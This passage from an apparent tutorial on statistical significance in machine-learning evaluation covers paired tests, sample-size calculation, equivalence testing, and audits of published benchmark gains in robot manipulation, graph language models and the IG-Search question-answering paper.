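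Var(*Z*) = 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

A positive *r* makes the variance larger than the 1 that the test assumes, so large values of *Z* are more common than they should be. The test is too lenient. Longjohn and colleagues make the same point about averages of task scores, whose variance is at least as large as the independence formula gives when tasks are positively correlated. For twelve tasks, the consequences are:

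| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of *Z* | False alarms at the 0.05 level | One-sided p-value, Softpick | One-sided p-value, QK-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 13% | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 1.79 | 18% | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 2.07 | 21% | 0.085 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 26% | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The published p-values are therefore lower bounds under positive correlation, although the paper calls them upper bounds. The confusion may come from the fact that positive correlation between the two methods' scores does make an unpaired test too cautious.

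How much this matters depends on *r*, the correlation between the results on two tasks across repeats of the experiment with new seeds. There is weak evidence in the study that *r* is small. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware, single tasks changed by up to 2.9 points. If those changes were independent, the averages of two runs would typically differ by about 0.35 points, and the three baseline runs suggest a typical difference of about 0.29. Four runs can't rule out a correlation of 0.2, but they show no sign of one.

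We can avoid estimating *r* by averaging the twelve tasks within each run and applying Welch's test to the run averages, because the spread of those averages already reflects any correlation between tasks. Zhao and colleagues did this and got two-sided p-values of 0.005 for Softpick and 0.015 for QK-Norm. They describe the two variants as the strongest of their kinds, so selection does affect these p-values, although they say that the number of changes they tested doesn't matter. Multiplied by 19, the p-value for Softpick is 0.10. For a claim about other tasks, the twelve per-task gains are the observations. Softpick was ahead on eleven of the twelve, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.006 in a sign test, and QK-Norm was ahead on nine, which gives 0.15.

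## How many datasets are enough, and what audits of published gains found

A paired test can miss a real gain if the suite has too few datasets. Before running experiments, researchers can estimate how many datasets they need from the spread of the per-dataset differences and the smallest gain they want to detect.

### The sample-size formula

In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, the average gain has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that cut-off 80% of the time, the true gain δ must lie another 0.842 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. So δ has to equal 2.486 standard errors. The standard error is *s*/√*N*, and solving for *N* gives

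*N* = 2.486² × *s*²/δ² = 6.18 × *s*²/δ²

In Demšar's example, the fourteen differences have a variance *s*² of 0.000415, so detecting a gain of 0.01 takes 6.18 × 0.000415/0.0001, or about 26 datasets. A test that treats the two columns as independent samples uses the sum of the columns' variances, 0.0508, in place of *s*², and requires about 3,140 datasets for each method.

| True gain in AUC | Datasets, paired test | Datasets per method, independent samples |
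|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 103 | 12,600 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 3,140 |
| 0.0155 | 11 | 1,310 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 790 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of datasets needed to detect it. The formula uses the normal curve, so it slightly underestimates the number needed for small suites. Campelo and Takahashi's exact version finds the smallest *N* at which the t-test has the required power, which adds one or two datasets to the paired figures.

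The estimate of 26 datasets is uncertain because its standard deviation comes from a pilot. Fourteen normally distributed differences with a standard deviation of 0.0204 are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.015 to 0.033, so the number of datasets needed could be as low as 14 or as high as 67. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises adding a margin to the calculated number for this reason.

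Researchers also have to choose δ. Campelo and Takahashi recommend setting it before the experiment to the smallest difference of practical importance, and Jarmak suggests the smallest improvement that would justify deploying the new method. If the suite is fixed, we can solve the formula for δ instead. Fourteen datasets with Demšar's spread give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.014, so the test will often miss smaller gains.

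When more datasets are not available, extra runs can reduce the noise within each dataset. Campelo and Takahashi show that the most efficient split gives each method runs in proportion to its standard deviation. If one method's scores have three times the standard deviation of the other's, giving the noisier method 15 of 20 runs makes the variance of the estimated difference 20% lower than giving each method ten.

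A study with low power also exaggerates the gains it detects. Suppose the true gain is 0.005 and we test on fourteen datasets. Fewer than one study in four would reach significance, and those would be the ones that happened to observe a large gain. By a normal approximation, the average gain in the significant studies would be about 0.012, more than twice the true one. Jarmak warns that a significant result from a weak experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect.

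### A non-significant result is not evidence of equality

C4.5+m+cf, the version of C4.5 that tunes two settings, beats C4.5+m by an average of 0.0068 over the fourteen datasets. The difference is not significant (paired *t* = 1.38, two-sided p = 0.19). The 95% interval runs from −0.004 to +0.017, so the data are consistent with no gain, but also with a gain larger than the one that made C4.5+m significantly better than C4.5.

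An **equivalence test** reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the methods differ by at least some margin Δ. A significant result is evidence that they differ by less than Δ. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true loss is Δ or more and one of the hypothesis that the true gain is Δ or more. Both must be significant, so the larger p-value is the p-value of the equivalence test. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

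The 90% interval for the gain of C4.5+m+cf over C4.5+m runs from −0.002 to +0.016. With a margin of 0.01, we can rule out a loss as large as the margin (p = 0.002) but not a gain that large (p = 0.26), so we can't call the methods equivalent. With a margin of 0.02, the larger of the two p-values is 0.009, so we can. As with a region of practical equivalence, the researcher must fix the margin in advance.

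Showing that two methods are equivalent usually takes more datasets than showing a gain as large as the equivalence margin. If the methods are equal, the constant in the formula rises from 6.18 to 8.56, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. With a margin of 0.01 and the spread of the differences between C4.5 and C4.5+m, the number of datasets needed rises from 26 to 36.

### Robot manipulation: what the averages can prove

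Papers on robot control often report only an average success rate, which is not enough to calculate a paired test. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, worked out what can still be concluded from such averages. Each benchmark in their study consists of simulated tasks, such as moving a bowl, with a fixed number of trials per task. They compared each new method with the previous best result, as reported in the new method's paper.

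On a single trial, the difference between two methods is +1, 0 or −1. The gap between their averages determines the sum of these differences but not how many trials the methods disagreed on, and the standard error depends on that number. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest and largest standard errors consistent with the published averages. A gain is provably significant if it is significant even with the largest standard error, and it cannot be significant if it is not significant even with the smallest. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

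Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with 50 trials each, and success rises from 95% to 97% (475 to 485 trials). At one extreme, the new method succeeded wherever the old one did and on ten more trials, all in the same task. This gives a test statistic of 3.5 and a one-sided p-value of 0.0002. At the other extreme, the old method's 25 failures and the new method's 15 all fell on different trials, so the methods disagreed on 40. This gives a statistic of 1.57 and a p-value of 0.058. A two-point gain is therefore inconclusive if only the success rates are known, but a gain of 2.2 points would be significant however the failures overlapped. If the old method had succeeded on only half the trials, the new one would have needed a gain of 7.2 points to guarantee significance.

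The share of claimed gains that were provably significant, at the one-sided 0.05 level, varied widely:

| Benchmark | Provably significant gains |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

About four in five claims on LIBERO and SimplerEnv were thus either inconclusive or too small to be significant. A paired test on the individual trials might still confirm many of these gains, so they were not necessarily noise. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the contrast between benchmarks to crowding. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results, so their scores lie further apart.

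The test treats the tasks as fixed and the trials as the observations, so even a provably significant gain applies only to the benchmark's tasks. It also doesn't correct for the number of claims. Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks require reporting the outcome of every trial, which would let anyone run the paired test.

### Language models on graphs: running the simple baselines

*Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) instead checked the strength of the baselines, for methods that use language models to classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. From three recent studies it recovered 24 tasks, each a dataset with a particular split into training, validation and test nodes. It ran four baselines that need little compute on the same splits.

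Two of the baselines use only the text, one through word counts and one through a small network on top of a ready-made embedding model. The other two also use the links. The best of these, Correct & Smooth, predicts from word counts and then adjusts each prediction using its neighbours. Podstawski tuned each baseline for 50 rounds and chose the settings on validation data. The reference for each task was the highest average the original paper reported for any method with a language model.

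His runs and the published runs were not paired, so he used Welch's test on the published averages and standard deviations, with Holm's correction. Two of the studies had divided by *n* instead of *n* − 1 in their standard deviations. He corrected for this, which makes a standard deviation from four runs 15% larger. The third study reported no standard deviations, so he could test only 22 of the 24 tasks.

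| Baseline | Median gap to the reference (points) | Within 3 points or better | Reference significantly higher | Reference significantly lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 5.5 | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Word counts and links | 3.0 | 12 of 24 | 16 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Correct & Smooth | 2.3 | 15 of 24 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Embeddings, no links | 2.8 | 12 of 24 | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

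A low-compute baseline often came within a few points of the language models, but the language models led Correct & Smooth by more than 10 points on a dataset built from Reddit. Podstawski concludes that several of the reported gains remain substantial.

The tasks without a significant difference are not ties, as he notes. On one version of the Citeseer dataset, Correct & Smooth scored 76.5% and the reference 76.7%, with four runs each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.4 points in favour of the reference to 3.0 points in favour of Correct & Smooth.

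These tests all treat training runs as the observations, so none of them shows whether language models help on graphs in general. To test that, we can treat the datasets as the sample and use the published gaps. The 24 tasks cover only 14 datasets, because some appear in two or three settings. After averaging within each dataset, the reference leads Correct & Smooth by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.1 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.007. This probably overstates the benefit of language models, because the reference is whichever of several methods scored best on the test data.

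### What no test repairs

**Datasets that favour the method.** Demšar built this problem into the simulated studies on which he compared four tests. He drew the ten datasets for each study with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−*kd*))

where *d* is the favoured algorithm's lead on the dataset and *k* sets the strength of the bias. At *k* = 0 every dataset is equally likely. At *k* = 15, a dataset where the favoured algorithm leads by 5 points is 2.1 times as likely to be drawn as one where it trails by 5. He could make two algorithms look more or less different without changing a single score. He notes that doing this in a real evaluation would be cheating, although a researcher can produce the same bias innocently by choosing datasets of the kind the method was designed for.

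Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and their differences vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 5 points. Drawing datasets with *k* = 15 would give the favoured method an average gain of about 1.7 points. A one-sided paired t-test on ten such datasets would be significant in about 27% of studies instead of 5%. With twenty datasets the rate would rise to about 45%, because a larger sample measures the biased average more precisely.

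A paired test uses only the reported scores, so it cannot detect that a baseline was run badly. Podstawski points to a paper in which a standard graph network scores 48.42% on Cora, a set of linked scientific papers, with 20 labelled examples per class. The network's original paper reported 81.5% with the same number of labels, although the input features differ. In another study's released code, he found that the text of one paper was matched with the label of another. With this mistake, a classifier using only word counts scored 29.1%, about the same as always guessing the largest class. Correcting it raised the score to 80.9%.

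Copying baseline scores from other papers carries a similar risk. Podstawski found two papers that reported scores 12.5 points apart for the same method on the same split, probably because the settings differed.

When researchers try many variants and keep the one with the highest test score, that score is partly luck. In the study of nineteen changes to the transformer, the average score varied by 0.208 points between runs. If all nineteen changes had been worthless, the best would still be expected to score about 0.4 points above the group's average.

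The size of this effect varies. Podstawski reconstructed one study's procedure of picking training settings by test accuracy and applied it to three simple methods on five datasets. The procedure raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on LIBERO and saved it at several stages of training. The version with the best test score averaged 97.6% over four groups of tasks, against 95.1% for the final version. Part of that gap may be real, since training for too long can make a model worse, but 2.5 points is more than the 2.2 that would count as provably significant in the example above.

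### Checking a published result

A reader can do much of this checking with a spreadsheet:

1. Copy the per-dataset scores of the two methods and subtract them.
2. Recompute a paired test and its confidence interval.
3. Look for one dataset that dominates the average, and repeat the test without it.
4. Ask what the test treated as independent.
5. Count the comparisons, including those that have no p-value.

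In Jarmak's example of the third step, one configuration of a coding agent led another by an average of 0.054 over five tasks. Its lead of 0.300 on one task contributed 0.060 to that average, more than the entire average lead. After three repeats per configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the average lead was 0.0035, which was not significant.

We can apply all five steps to *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which reports p < 0.01 from a paired t-test over seven question-answering benchmarks. The method, also called IG-Search, trains a language model to answer questions with the help of a search engine. During training, the model earns a reward for each search, based on how much the retrieved documents raise its confidence in the correct answer. The score is the share of answers that exactly match an accepted one. The method has two versions, Base and Instruct,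 which start from different releases of the same model.

Liang and colleagues ran their test against AutoRefine, which their method builds on, but their abstract claims gains over two other methods, MR-Search and GiGPO. The table gives the differences in percentage points for all three.

| Benchmark | Questions | Base against AutoRefine | Base against MR-Search | Instruct against GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
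| NQ | 3,610 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | +1.7 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| PopQA | 14,267 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | +3.1 | +1.7 | +6.2 |
| 2Wiki | 12,576 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +7.0 |
| Musique | 2,417 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +6.5 |
| Bamboogle | 125 | +4.6 | +4.6 | −21.7 |
| **Average** | | **+2.5** | **+1.5** | **+0.9** |
| Paired *t* | | 5.61 | 2.68 | 0.24 |
| Two-sided p-value | | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
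| Average without Bamboogle | | +2.1 | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| Two-sided p-value without Bamboogle | | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The published claim that IG-Search beats AutoRefine holds. The p-value is about 0.001, the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 3.5 points, and leaving out Bamboogle hardly changes the result. However, the p-value is below 0.01 only if the differences are assumed to be normal. IG-Search won on all seven benchmarks, but a sign-flip test, which doesn't assume normality, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.016 with seven differences.

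The comparison between IG-Search and GiGPO depends on Bamboogle, which has only 125 of the more than 51,000 questions. With Bamboogle included, IG-Search's average gain is 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −8.5 to +10.3). Without it, IG-Search is 4.7 points ahead. GiGPO scores 64.1% on Bamboogle, while no other method in the table scores above 42.4%, and sampling noise on 125 questions can't explain a gap that large. Liang and colleagues took some baseline scores from the original papers, so the first check should be whether GiGPO's score came from the same questions and the same scoring rule.

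The test against AutoRefine treats the seven benchmarks as independent, but they share a search engine and a copy of Wikipedia, and the same trained models produced all the scores. Under the formula for a common correlation, the result stays significant at the 0.05 level unless the differences have an average correlation above about 0.38. Liang and colleagues also trained each method three times. Welch's test on the run averages gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.015, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

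The new reward's settings were chosen on NQ and HotpotQA, two of the seven benchmarks. On the other five, the average gain is 2.7 points, with a p-value of 0.006, so choosing the settings on those two doesn't explain the gain either.

The paper reports a p-value for only one of its three comparisons. With Holm's correction for three tests, the gain over AutoRefine remains significant, but the gain over MR-Search does not, because its p-value of 0.04 is above the second threshold of 0.025. The evidence that the new reward is an improvement is good for AutoRefine, weaker for MR-Search, and unclear for GiGPO until someone explains the Bamboogle score.

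### What to report

This check was possible because Liang and colleagues printed every per-dataset score. A paper that gives only the averages leaves readers with bounds like those that Jiang and colleagues calculated. Each score should come with enough decimals and with the number of runs and test items behind it. For the comparison itself, readers need the average difference with its confidence interval, the name of the test, whether it was one-sided or two-sided, and *N*, along with what the *N* observations were. For Demšar's example, one sentence is enough:

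*Over 14 datasets, C4.5+m gained 0.0155 in AUC on average (95% interval 0.004 to 0.027; two-sided paired t-test on per-dataset differences, t = 2.85, p = 0.014).*

Researchers who report a one-sided p-value should state when they chose the direction of the test. Those who compare several methods should give the number of comparisons and show the uncorrected p-values next to any corrected ones.

Some problems cannot be detected by any test, so researchers should say how they chose the datasets, whether they did so before or after seeing results, and how many variants they tried. Podstawski recommends giving baselines the same tuning budget as the new method, choosing settings only on validation data, and marking every score copied from another paper.
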